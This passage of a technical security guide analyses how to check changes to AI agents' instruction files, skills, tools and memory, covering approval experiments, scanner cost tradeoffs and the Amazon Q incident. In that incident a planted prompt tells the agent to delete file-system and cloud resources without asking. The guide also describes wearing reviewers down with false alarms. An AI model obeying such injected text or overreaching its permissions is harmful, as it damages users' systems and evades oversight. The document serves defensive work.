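| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |
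| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, details, original rules and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, same facts arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The gap probably comes from how often people saw a bad request and what else they were doing. In the two smaller experiments, participants only had to judge requests, and they should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous command in a session. Real tampering is even rarer, so their test is closer to everyday use in this respect. None of the three experiments tested edits to instruction sources, which are often less obvious than a destructive command.

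Developers rate their own care more highly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Some (31.8%) said they check the named file, which is sensible but would not have helped against GhostApproval.

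Research on older kinds of warning supports the same conclusion. Hossain and colleagues summarise findings that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. They also note that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works, so a low refusal rate is partly due to the design of the prompt.

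### Whether more prompts mean more safety

Yan's experiment gives some evidence that they do. The group asked to approve every action saw 18 prompts and blocked the most overreach. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw about 11 prompts on average but blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

Most of the rules this group wrote (114 of 140) told the assistant to ask each time. When it asked about an excessive action, the group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful with the rest. This comparison is slightly weaker because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rule-writing group.

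But 18 prompts in one short session is a light load. Anthropic says Claude Code's prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and many users have stopped making them. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks turned off. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster.

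*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a set-up script also authorises whatever the script contains.

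Each extra prompt can therefore help people catch a problem while reducing the attention they give to other prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires and found that sending more actions for approval could make the overall system less safe. The study didn't observe real reviewers, but its result is consistent with the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers.

Vendors have started to let software make these decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a mode for OpenAI's Codex in which a second agent approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of Codex's restricted environment. Anthropic made a similar mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August.

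This change could leave instruction files less protected. In the design Anthropic described earlier in the year, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because people can review them later in version control. Under that design, an agent might change the project's instruction file without triggering a prompt or an automated check, and the owner's review would be the first check on the edit. Anthropic's classifier also missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

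### Approval by someone outside the team

Some companies go further and send changes to a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that approves releases. The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery. *Streamlining change approval* reports that DORA's 2019 research found that more formal outside review went with slower delivery, but found no evidence that it went with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

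The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by three of the programme's researchers, had similarly found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and had "no correlation with change fail rate" (as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

These are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board. The change fail rate also mostly reflects accidents, so a board that stopped one act of sabotage a year would have prevented a lot of damage without noticeably changing the rate. The findings are good evidence against expecting a distant committee to catch ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about tampering.

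DORA's reasons still apply to instruction sources. People far from a change may not understand its effects, and a process that treats all changes alike wastes attention on harmless ones. DORA recommends review by a colleague when the author submits the change, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. Review by a colleague also meets the common regulatory requirement that nobody approve their own work. For the restart server, an engineer on the platform team should review a new description, since a committee member may never have used the tool.

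### What makes review work better

Giving the approver better information has the clearest support. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding the exact details, the user's original rules and a full log raised refusals of harmful requests from 45.0% to 67.5%. The median decision time also rose from 16 to 39 seconds, and volunteers refused slightly more legitimate requests.

Arranging the same facts around the consequence of the action seemed to help further and cut the median time to 33 seconds. The size of the extra gain is uncertain, because after adjustment the plausible change in unsafe approvals ranged from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 4. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

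An owner approving a change to an instruction source should see a diff against the approved version, with a short statement above it of what the change would allow. "This edit lets the agent restart production services without asking" is much easier to judge than a changed line in a tool description. The statement should come from software that compares the two versions, because a hijacked agent could describe its own edit misleadingly. The diff should be shown in full so that the owner can check the statement against it.

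Asking people to approve larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people engage with plans, though it doesn't measure how well they detect attacks, because they reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. A team can likewise review one complete change to an instruction file instead of a dozen separate edits.

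Adversa AI recommends a separate dialog for anything that starts a program or widens permissions, with each program listed and refusal as the default. This adds little approval work for the operations agent, whose settings rarely change.

Routine requests should not reach a person. When too many ordinary actions go to review, OpenAI advises Codex users to start by adjusting the boundary of the agent's restricted environment so that safe work proceeds without approval. For the operations agent, this could mean letting it read logs and write to a scratch folder without asking.

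The remaining workload is manageable for most of the agent's sources. The sources other than memory change 20 times a month in total, and reviewing those changes at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours. Reviewing the 150 memory notes at the same pace would take another 25 hours, and an owner who tried to do so would probably soon start approving them without reading them.

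## Choosing how strict the check should be

Reviewing every change to the operations agent's instruction sources would take about 28 hours a month, so most operators will let an automated check decide which updates a person sees. How strict the check should be depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm a missed attack or a wrongly blocked update does. If one update in 1,000 is malicious, the stricter of two scanners from Yang and colleagues' comparison is worth using only if a missed attack does at least about 5,500 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked update.

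### The expected cost of an update

Let p be the base rate of tampering, r the check's recall and f its false positive rate. M is the loss from missed tampering, and B is the loss from a wrongly blocked update.

- An update is malicious with probability p, and the check misses a malicious update with probability 1 − r. Missed tampering therefore adds p(1 − r)M to the average cost.
- An update is legitimate with probability 1 − p, and the check flags a legitimate update with probability f. False positives therefore add (1 − p)fB.

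Adding the two gives:

Expected cost per update = p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)fB

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) applies the same formula to software that monitors a computer or network for break-ins. Its B includes the responder's time and the disruption to users during the investigation. Its M includes the damage done before someone stops the intruder, the cost of restoring the system, and any errors the system makes under the intruder's influence. For an agent that can restart services, those errors could be the largest part of M.

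The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) gives a more general version with a separate cost for each of the four possible outcomes. If cleaning up after a caught attack is expensive, M should be the cost of missing an attack minus the cost of catching it.

Now compare a lighter check, with rates r₁ and f₁, and a stricter one, with rates r₂ and f₂. The stricter check saves p(r₂ − r₁)M in missed tampering and adds (1 − p)(f₂ − f₁)B in false positives. It pays if the saving is larger than the addition, which means:

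M/B > (f₂ − f₁)/(r₂ − r₁) × (1 − p)/p

The number of extra false positives for each extra attack caught equals the rise in the false positive rate per point of extra recall, multiplied by the number of legitimate updates per malicious one.

### Two scanners at three base rates

Yang and colleagues tested skill-vetter and skill-scanner with Qwen3.6. Skill-vetter had 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false positive rate, while skill-scanner had 95.1% recall and a 17.8% false positive rate. Although these are separate programs rather than two settings of one, the tradeoff is calculated the same way. Moving from skill-vetter to skill-scanner adds 2.1 percentage points of recall and 11.5 points of false positives, or about 5.5 points of false positives for each point of recall.

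Suppose 10 of 10,000 updates are malicious. For the operations agent, 10,000 updates would be nearly five years of changes. On average, skill-vetter would flag about 629 legitimate updates and miss 0.7 attacks, while skill-scanner would flag about 1,778 and miss 0.5. The stricter scanner raises about 5,500 extra false alarms for each extra attack it catches. If an engineer spends only ten minutes on each false alarm, a missed attack would have to create more than 900 hours of work to justify switching to skill-scanner.

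The base rate of attacks strongly affects the number of misses but hardly changes the number of false positives. At 1 malicious update in 100, one scanner would flag about 624 legitimate updates and miss 7.0 attacks, while the other would flag about 1,762 and miss 4.9. At 1 in 100,000, the first would flag about 630 and miss an average of 0.007, while the second would flag about 1,780 and miss an average of 0.005.

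The table shows how many times worse a miss must be than a false positive for each step to be worthwhile. In the last column, the operator holds every update for approval, as a lockfile does with new releases. The false positive rate is then 100%, and recall is also 100% if the person approving never misses an attack.

| Base rate | skill-vetter instead of no check | skill-scanner instead of skill-vetter | Holding everything instead of skill-scanner |
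|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 540 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 68 | 5,500 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,800 | 550,000 | 1.7 million |

Ulvila and Gaffney found similar ranges for an intrusion detector when a miss was 500 times as harmful as a false alarm. If fewer than about 1 in 15 million attempts to use the system were intrusions, the best choice was to ignore the detector. If more than about 1 in 140 were, the best choice was to treat every attempt as an intrusion.

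Some model changes add far fewer false positives than others for the same gain in recall. Switching skillspector from Qwen3.6 to DeepSeek-V4 raised its recall by 17 points and its false positive rate by 3. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that switch is worthwhile if a miss is at least about 190 times as harmful as a false positive. For switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 to be worthwhile, a miss would have to be more than about 15,000 times as harmful.

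### How reliable the comparison is

These rates were measured on whole skills rather than edits. They are a reasonable starting point for the operations agent's twelve skills but a much weaker one for its instruction file. In Skill-Inject, the dataset that most closely resembles tampering with an approved source, skill-scanner caught 85 of the 100 altered skills and skill-vetter caught 88. The difference of three could easily be chance, and it gives no reason to expect skill-scanner to catch more malicious edits than skill-vetter.

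The overall recall gap is also small for the sample size. Skill-vetter missed 62 of 884 malicious skills and skill-scanner missed 43 of 886. If these were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about zero to 4.4 percentage points. At 4.4 points, the break-even ratio for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 2,600. At zero, skill-scanner is never the better choice, however harmful a miss is. Both scanners judged the same skills, so comparing their results skill by skill would give a better estimate than these totals.

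### Adding a human reviewer

The calculation so far assumes that flagging an attack stops it. But a flagged update often goes to a person, who may approve it. If reviewers catch a share h of the attacks the scanner flags, the scanner and reviewers together catch a share r × h of all attacks.

The table uses assumed, not measured, rates at which reviewers catch flagged attacks: 98% with skill-vetter's lighter workload and 90% with skill-scanner's heavier one. The base rate is again 1 in 1,000.

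| Per 10,000 updates | skill-vetter | skill-scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms to review | 639 | 1,788 |
| Review time at ten minutes each | 106 hours | 298 hours |
| Attacks the scanner flags | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| Flagged attacks that reviewers catch (assumed) | 98% | 90% |
| Attacks caught overall | 91% | 86% |
| Attacks missed, out of 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The stricter scanner now misses more attacks and creates more work, so it is the worse choice however missed attacks are weighed against extra work. It would catch more attacks overall only if its reviewers caught at least 95.8% of the attacks it flagged. A drop of just over two percentage points in the share they catch is enough to erase its advantage.

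It is uncertain whether real reviewers would get worse by that much. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had already seen many prompts refused dangerous commands much less often, which suggests that workload matters. But an operator could hire more reviewers as alarms increase. If that kept their performance steady, skill-scanner would catch slightly more attacks, and the operator would include the extra staff time in B.

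### Running both scanners

An operator can also run two scanners and block an update if either one flags it, or only if both do. Ulvila and Gaffney give formulas for two detectors with independent errors, where r₁ and r₂ are the detectors' recalls and f₁ and f₂ are their false positive rates. Under the "both" rule, recall is r₁r₂ and the false positive rate is f₁f₂. Under the "either" rule, an attack gets through only if both detectors miss it, so recall is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). The false positive rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

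| Rule, for 10,000 updates with 10 attacks | Recall | Legitimate updates flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scanners must flag it | 88.4% | 112 | 1.2 |
| skill-vetter alone | 93.0% | 629 | 0.7 |
| skill-scanner alone | 95.1% | 1,778 | 0.5 |
| Either scanner flags it | 99.7% | 2,296 | 0.03 |

If the two tools' errors were independent, the "both" rule would be better than skill-vetter alone when a miss was less than about 1,100 times as harmful as a false positive. The "either" rule would be better than skill-vetter when a miss was more than about 2,500 times as harmful, and skill-scanner alone would never be the best choice.

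But these two scanners' errors are unlikely to be independent. Both used Qwen3.6 to read the same text, so an attack that one scanner missed would probably get past the other too. The table would then underestimate how many attacks the "either" rule misses and how many false alarms the "both" rule raises. The operator can measure the overlap by running both scanners on the same updates and on some planted attacks.

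### The base-rate argument

Security researchers had this problem long before there were AI agents. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000, imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of alarms that are real:

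Share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy without considering how rare the event is. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. Cutting recall to 70% would lower that share only to about 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms.

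If 1 in 1,000 skills were malicious, about 1 in 69 of skill-vetter's alarms would be real, compared with 1 in 188 for skill-scanner. For half of skill-vetter's alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.09%. ClawHub's engine may have had a false positive rate that low, but it missed most of the malicious skills.

The operations agent produces far fewer events than Axelsson's installation. At skill-vetter's rate, the agent's 170 monthly changes would raise about 11 false alarms, few enough for the team to read easily. But Axelsson thought staff would learn to ignore such alarms even if they had time to investigate each one. He relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He knew of no comparable experiments in computer security.

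Ulvila and Gaffney object to judging a detector by its false alarm rate alone, because that leaves out what each error costs. A scanner with 68 false alarms for every real one can still be worth running if a missed attack costs more than 68 times as much as a false alarm. Their criticism is fair, but it holds only while someone keeps reading the alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

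There is some evidence that a skill scanner can avoid most false alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that the researchers' scanner flagged 620 skills in a collection called Wild-Skills-150K. They checked all 620 by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious, so about 65% of the alarms were real. If the collection holds about 150,000 skills, as its name suggests, the scanner wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of the rest. However, the researchers did not check every skill that passed, so the scan does not show how many attacks the scanner missed.

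### When the base rate is unknown

The formula needs a value for p, and the operator usually has to guess it. Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective. The published shares of malicious skills range from 0.16% in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a survey of public skills, to 12% in Koi Security's audit of ClawHub. *MalSkills* reports 400 malicious skills out of 150,000, or about 0.27%.

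Even a careful count can be too low or too high. *Technical Report* (2026) describes another scan of ClawHub, which confirmed 76 malicious skills. That count may be too low because the researchers did not have time to check everything their detectors flagged. It may also be inflated, since they counted copies published under different names separately and noticed that attackers often uploaded many skills at once.

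All these figures describe skills in public registries, and none covers edits to a team's own AGENTS.md. An operator needs the share of malicious updates among the sources an agent already uses, which could be much lower. A team that has never found an attack cannot assume that p is zero, partly because it may have missed one.

A range is often enough, however. Cárdenas and colleagues combine the base rate and the costs into one number, so an operator can see how far the estimates can move before a different setting would cost less. Suppose the operator thinks p is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and that a miss costs between 200 and 2,000 times as much as a false positive. For any p in that range, Skill-scanner is worth using only if a miss costs at least 5,500 times as much as a false positive, so the operator can reject it without a better estimate.

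Deciding whether to run skill-vetter at all is harder. It is worth running if p is 1 in 1,000, where the break-even ratio is 68, but not if p is 1 in 100,000, where the ratio is 6,800. Better data on attacks would help with this decision, so any time the operator has for estimating p is best spent on it.

### When attackers respond to the check

Expected-cost calculations usually treat p, r and f as fixed. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that an attacker can change all three, by attacking more often, disguising attacks so that they pass, or sending harmless changes that trigger alarms. Triggering false alarms is easy wherever strangers can propose changes. Someone could submit a dozen harmless pull requests that mention credentials, then send the malicious one once the reviewer is tired of false alarms. Axelsson cites a 1948 source that describes a similar trick, where an intruder tackles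 a building's alarm during working hours, when staff are more used to false alarms.

Cárdenas and colleagues propose deciding how far an attacker could plausibly move each number, then comparing the checks at the worst point within those limits. If attackers can disguise a share e of their attacks well enough to pass, recall falls from r to r(1 − e). If they can make a share d of harmless updates trigger alarms, the false positive rate rises from f to d + f(1 − d).

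As an invented example, suppose attackers can disguise 30% of attacks from skill-vetter but only 10% from skill-scanner. Their recall falls to 65.1% and 85.6%, respectively. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, skill-scanner becomes the better choice once a miss does about 560 times as much harm as a false positive, rather than 5,500 times. If skill-scanner were easier to fool, it might never be the better choice. A scanner's resistance to disguised attacks can therefore matter much more than a two-point lead on a fixed test.

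For the base rate, the worst case is usually the top of the plausible range. The limits on evasion are much harder to set, as Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge. Skill-vetter's recall with Qwen3.6 fell to about 29% on an unfamiliar benchmark, even though nobody was trying to fool that scanner. If an operator allows for every conceivable attack, the worst-case method will lead to holding every update, which maximizes the reviewers' workload. The limits should come from planted attacks that the team has tried against the check.

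### When one loss outweighs all the others

An average is a poor guide if a few enormous losses cause most of the damage. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that when organisations lost people's personal data, the probability of losing at least V identities fell in proportion to 1/V^0.7. A loss at least ten times as large was therefore about a fifth as likely. A distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, so the average of past losses tends to keep rising as more incidents occur.

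Later studies also found very uneven losses, but they do not agree that the mean is infinite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) analysed financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that the mean exceeded the median in every category. Its estimates varied widely, and some were consistent with an infinite mean. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that breaches caused by hacking at US firms were becoming more heavy-tailed, but the two distributions that fitted them well both have finite means. None of these studies measured damage caused by AI agents.

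An agent can damage only what it can reach, so M is finite. If it were infinite, the formula would always favour the strictest check, however many false positives it produced. Suppose losses start at 1 unit and follow Maillart and Sornette's curve up to a cap. The average loss is about 208 units with a cap of 1,000,000 units, and about 24 with a cap of 1,000. Lowering the cap from 1,000,000 to 1,000 cuts the average loss by 88%, much more than the switch to skill-scanner reduces misses.

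An operator for whom a single missed attack could be ruinous can limit the chance of missing any, instead of minimising the average loss. If ten attacks arrive and the scanner catches or misses each one independently, skill-vetter has a 52% chance of missing at least one, and skill-scanner has a 40% chance. Keeping that chance below 5% would require 99.5% recall, more than any scanner achieved in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The operator would need another check that catches different attacks, or tighter limits on what the agent can do.

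Real attacks also tend to arrive in groups. Guo and colleagues found that 607 of the 703 malicious skills they collected from ClawHub used a fake prerequisite to deliver the attack. If ten attacks are copies of one another, a scanner may catch all ten or none. Skill-vetter would still miss 0.7 on average, but it would have a 7% chance of missing all ten, whereas with ten unrelated attacks it would have a 52% chance of missing at least one. If the ten copies reached ten different agents, missing them all could mean losing control of every agent on the same day.

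## Setting the rules for agents with infrastructure access

Agents that run servers can do the most damage when someone tampers with them, but they are also disrupted the most when a check blocks their updates. Chen and colleagues studied self-hosted agents and counted how many of their own memory, instruction and configuration files the agents changed per session. The average was 2.09 for operations work, 0.83 for knowledge work, 0.74 for general assistance and 0.15 for coding. The researchers also tested file locks, which prevent changes to a file. The locks that stopped every tampering method tested also rejected an approved edit. An operator who locked all these files would therefore block changes to about two files in every operations session, but only about one file in every seven coding sessions.

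The difference may be smaller in real use. The researchers wrote the operations tasks partly to make the agent configure itself, while the coding tasks came from a public benchmark that gives an agent little reason to do so. Still, operations work depends on facts that change from day to day, such as which cluster is under repair.

Even without a better scanner, an operator can ease the conflict between false positives and missed tampering. Removing some of the agent's permissions limits the harm from an attack that the check misses. The operator can also provide a quick route for legitimate updates, so that a strict check is less disruptive.

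### The Amazon Q release of July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that its Visual Studio Code extension had nearly one million installs. In July 2025, an intruder added a prompt to the extension instructing the agent to destroy the user's system, and Amazon published the altered extension in an official release.

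The intruder got in through a build server. AWS (2025) explains that its CodeBuild service could build pull requests automatically, including those from strangers. A malicious pull request could read the build machine's memory and copy the token CodeBuild used to access the project's repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes this project's token as "inappropriately scoped". The token allowed the intruder to commit code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

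Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the changes through public GitHub records. On Sunday 13 July, the intruder put the malicious prompt in a file that looked like a backup. Twenty minutes later, they changed the packaging script to fetch this file and build it into the extension. The script did this only in production builds, so a test build would have looked normal. The prompt instructed the agent to "delete file-system and cloud resources", as quoted in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The code around it started Amazon Q with options that let it use any tool without stopping to ask the user.

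It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the change. AWS's bulletins don't mention anyone approving it, and Zenity Labs could not establish how the commit reached the main branch. Corey Quinn, a cloud consultant quoted by The Stack, says someone merged a pull request. AWS instead describes a commit made with the stolen token, which would mean the intruder avoided review rather than fooling a reviewer.

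Checking the publisher would not have protected customers, because the genuine publisher released version 1.84.0. A lockfile would have held it for approval. According to Zenity Labs' timeline, it was the newest release for about 31 hours before 1.85.0 replaced it, so a team that waited two days before accepting any update would have skipped it. But a team that already had the bad version would have waited two days for the fix.

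No check is known to have limited the harm. AWS found that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and Toulas reports that the intruder made the code defective on purpose to send a message about security. Quinn doubts that AWS can know that nothing happened, because the prompt told the agent to log its deletions only on the user's own machine. AWS's conclusion does not depend on those logs, since code with a syntax error should fail everywhere. But that conclusion is hard to reconcile with The Stack's statement that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines.

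AWS replaced the credentials. It advised customers to stop automatically building pull requests from strangers and to revoke write permissions that a build does not need. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that branch protection, signed commits or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack.

A later case shows a limit to branch protection. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a weak filter on who could trigger CodeBuild exposed the token of an automation account with full administrator rights over another AWS repository. Anyone with the token could push code to the main branch and approve pull requests, so requiring one approval would have added very little protection. AWS replaced credentials, added protection to builds that hold tokens, and found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used the weakness (AWS, 2026).

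### What security agencies advise

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Giving an agent administrator rights over a production cloud account clearly goes against that advice.

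For companies that run such agents anyway, several of the agencies' recommendations apply directly to instruction sources:

- Allow only approved tools, in approved versions, and verify them regularly.
- Do not let agents change their own privileges.
- Restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Match the approval to the stakes. Agreement between several agents is enough for moderate stakes, but high stakes also need a person.
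- Keep a known-good version and a way to return to it.

Agents that load the same instruction source may all believe the same malicious text, just as two scanners built on one model may miss the same attack. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about that source.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to limit permissions and keep human approval for high-impact actions. It also recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges later.

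### Reducing permissions instead of tightening the check

If one update in 1,000 is malicious, the stricter of the two scanners compared, skill-scanner, is worth using only when a missed malicious update does at least about 5,500 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked update. If a wrongly blocked update costs $25, mostly in an engineer's time, the stricter scanner pays for itself only when a missed malicious update costs more than about $137,000.

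If a missed attack on a coding agent on a developer's laptop would cost $50,000, or 2,000 times as much as a wrongly blocked update, the lighter scanner, skill-vetter, is the better choice. For a production agent that could cause $1 million of damage, the ratio is 40,000, so skill-scanner is better.

Suppose the operator removes the production agent's rights to delete data or change access rules, and limits it to restarting one service at a time. If a missed attack then costs $100,000, the ratio falls to 4,000 and skill-vetter becomes the better choice again.

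The table shows the expected cost of 10,000 updates, 10 of them malicious. The dollar amounts are illustrative. The scanner rows assume a flagged attack never takes effect, and the last row assumes the person approving updates never misses an attack.

| | Laptop agent | Production agent | Production agent with fewer permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed attack | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
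| Ratio to a wrongly blocked update | 2,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected cost with skill-vetter | $51,000 | $716,000 | $86,000 |
| Expected cost with skill-scanner | $69,000 | $534,000 | $93,000 |
| Expected cost of holding every update | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Cutting the production agent's permissions and keeping the lighter scanner saves about 88%, compared with about 25% for switching to the stricter scanner. If updates are as frequent as they are for the example operations agent, cutting permissions saves about $92,000 a year compared with using skill-scanner and leaving the permissions alone. The cut is worth making if having engineers do the work taken from the agent costs less than $92,000 a year.

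Holding every update for approval looks cheapest for the production agent with full permissions only if the approver catches more than 97% of attacks. In the approval experiments, volunteers refused only about 76% of harmful requests, even with the best display.

Cutting permissions is valuable in all of the following cases, but the choice between scanners is less certain. For the agent that can do $1 million of damage, skill-scanner is better only if more than about 1 update in 7,300 is malicious. It also loses its advantage if a wrongly blocked update costs more than about $180, which is plausible when the update is a warning not to deploy to a broken cluster. But if skill-scanner's true lead in recall is 4.4 percentage points, the top of its plausible range, it would remain the better choice even for the agent with fewer permissions.

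#### Enforcing the limits

Permission limits must be set somewhere an attacker cannot change by editing an instruction source. The rule "Never delete a database" in AGENTS.md gives no protection against someone who can remove it. The cloud account has to block the deletion even if the agent requests it.

The agencies illustrate this with an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it installs the patch and deletes the logs. If its account could write only to the folders that patches change, the deletion would fail whether the request came from an insider or a tampered instruction file.

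The systems that carry out the agent's requests should check its permission every time. The agencies warn that an agent that checks only once, at start-up, can keep using a permission that no longer applies. The agent also should not be able to write to the logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot erase the record of what it did.

#### Splitting the agent

The agencies also recommend separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. For the example operations agent, this would largely resolve the conflict between safety and frequent changes. One agent could read logs and diagnose faults with read-only credentials. It would load the memory folder and the twelve skills, which together account for 162 of the 170 monthly changes. Another agent could restart services and change the cloud account, using only the instruction file, the settings and the two tool servers. Those sources change about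 eight times a month, so a person could review every change in about 80 minutes a month.

The weak point is the message between the two agents. If the first agent could send free text, a malicious skill could use it to instruct the second. The message should therefore have only fixed fields, such as an action chosen from a list and the name of an existing service. If hijacked, the first agent could still request unnecessary restarts, so the restart server should limit restarts per hour.

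### Rules by source and access level

The rules in the table are inferred from the evidence on scanners, signatures, human approval and past attacks, and are not an official standard. "Read only" covers agents that can look at systems but not change them. "Test systems" covers agents that can change system copies that serve no customers and hold no live data.

| Source | Read only | Test systems | Production |
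|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Compare with the approved baseline at every load. A colleague reviews changes. | The same, with a scan of each change. | The file's owner approves each change and cannot be its author. The agent cannot write to the file. |
| Settings and start-up commands | An administrator approves changes. The agent cannot write to them. | The same. | Manage them centrally. Two people approve anything that starts a program or adds a permission. |
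| Tool servers | Pin the version. | Use a lockfile and compare tool descriptions at every load. | The same, and an owner approves each new release or description. Withhold the tool if a check fails. |
| Skills | Scan before installation and pin the version. | Scan every update and try it on test data. | Use as few as possible, with no instructions fetched from the web. Wait two days, scan, then have an owner approve. |
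| Saved memory | Let the agent write. Scan new notes and delete old ones. | The same, but keep these notes out of production sessions. | Load only notes that a person has approved. |

An agent belongs in the column for the most powerful credentials it can reach, even if nobody meant it to use them. Agents that run on build servers or whose merges trigger a release therefore often belong under "Production". Help Net Security lists deployment keys, signing certificates and cloud tokens among the credentials that a malicious project file could reach on a build server, where there is no prompt to stop it.

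Read-only agents can have lighter rules, but they can still leak what they read, and logs and configuration files often contain passwords. The operator should limit which outside addresses the agent can contact, so that an attack that the checks miss has far fewer ways to send the data out.

Settings need an administrator's approval at every level because they can run commands without involving the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes such a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. After a user trusted a project, commands in its configuration files could run automatically.

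The two-day wait for skills is based on the Amazon Q case and would stop only attacks that someone discovers quickly. It would have done little against TrojanPony, whose copies of popular skills stayed online for months. An urgent security fix should skip the wait and use the route for urgent changes.

The rule for saved memory restricts current practice the most, since agents normally reload whatever they wrote. Nobody would have to approve all 150 notes a month, because most notes from a diagnostic session are probably useless to an agent that restarts services. An engineer could pick and approve the ten most useful notes each month in less than two hours. The production agent would learn more slowly, which is a drawback if its tasks depend on recent experience.

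### What to do when a check fails

A failed check can mean an attack, a publisher's expired key or an outage at the server that stores the signatures. The harness usually cannot distinguish these cases, so the operator has to decide in advance how the harness should respond.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | There is other evidence of an attack, or no approved copy exists | Nobody does the agent's work, and an attacker can stop the agent by setting off the check |
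| Run the last approved version | The harness has a protected copy and the new text can wait | The old text may lack an urgent warning or a security fix |
| Continue with reduced permissions | The agent's diagnoses are still useful to people | Malicious text may still steer the agent or leak data |

The last approved version is usually the best default. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for others, had two global outages in late 2025, and a faulty update to its bot-detection data triggered the one in November. It then adopted a similar rule, so its software now keeps using the last known good configuration when it cannot read a new one. If no earlier version is available, some systems carry on without the feature and others stop, depending on which does less harm. The bot-detection system, for example, would keep customers' traffic flowing.

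That last choice is dangerous for instruction sources, because Cloudflare was planning mainly for accidents. An attacker who knows an agent loads unverified instructions during an outage has a reason to cause one. For example, they could overload the website that hosts the signatures and then replace the instruction file. An agent that can change anything should therefore never load a source that failed its check, though it may be able to work without that source.

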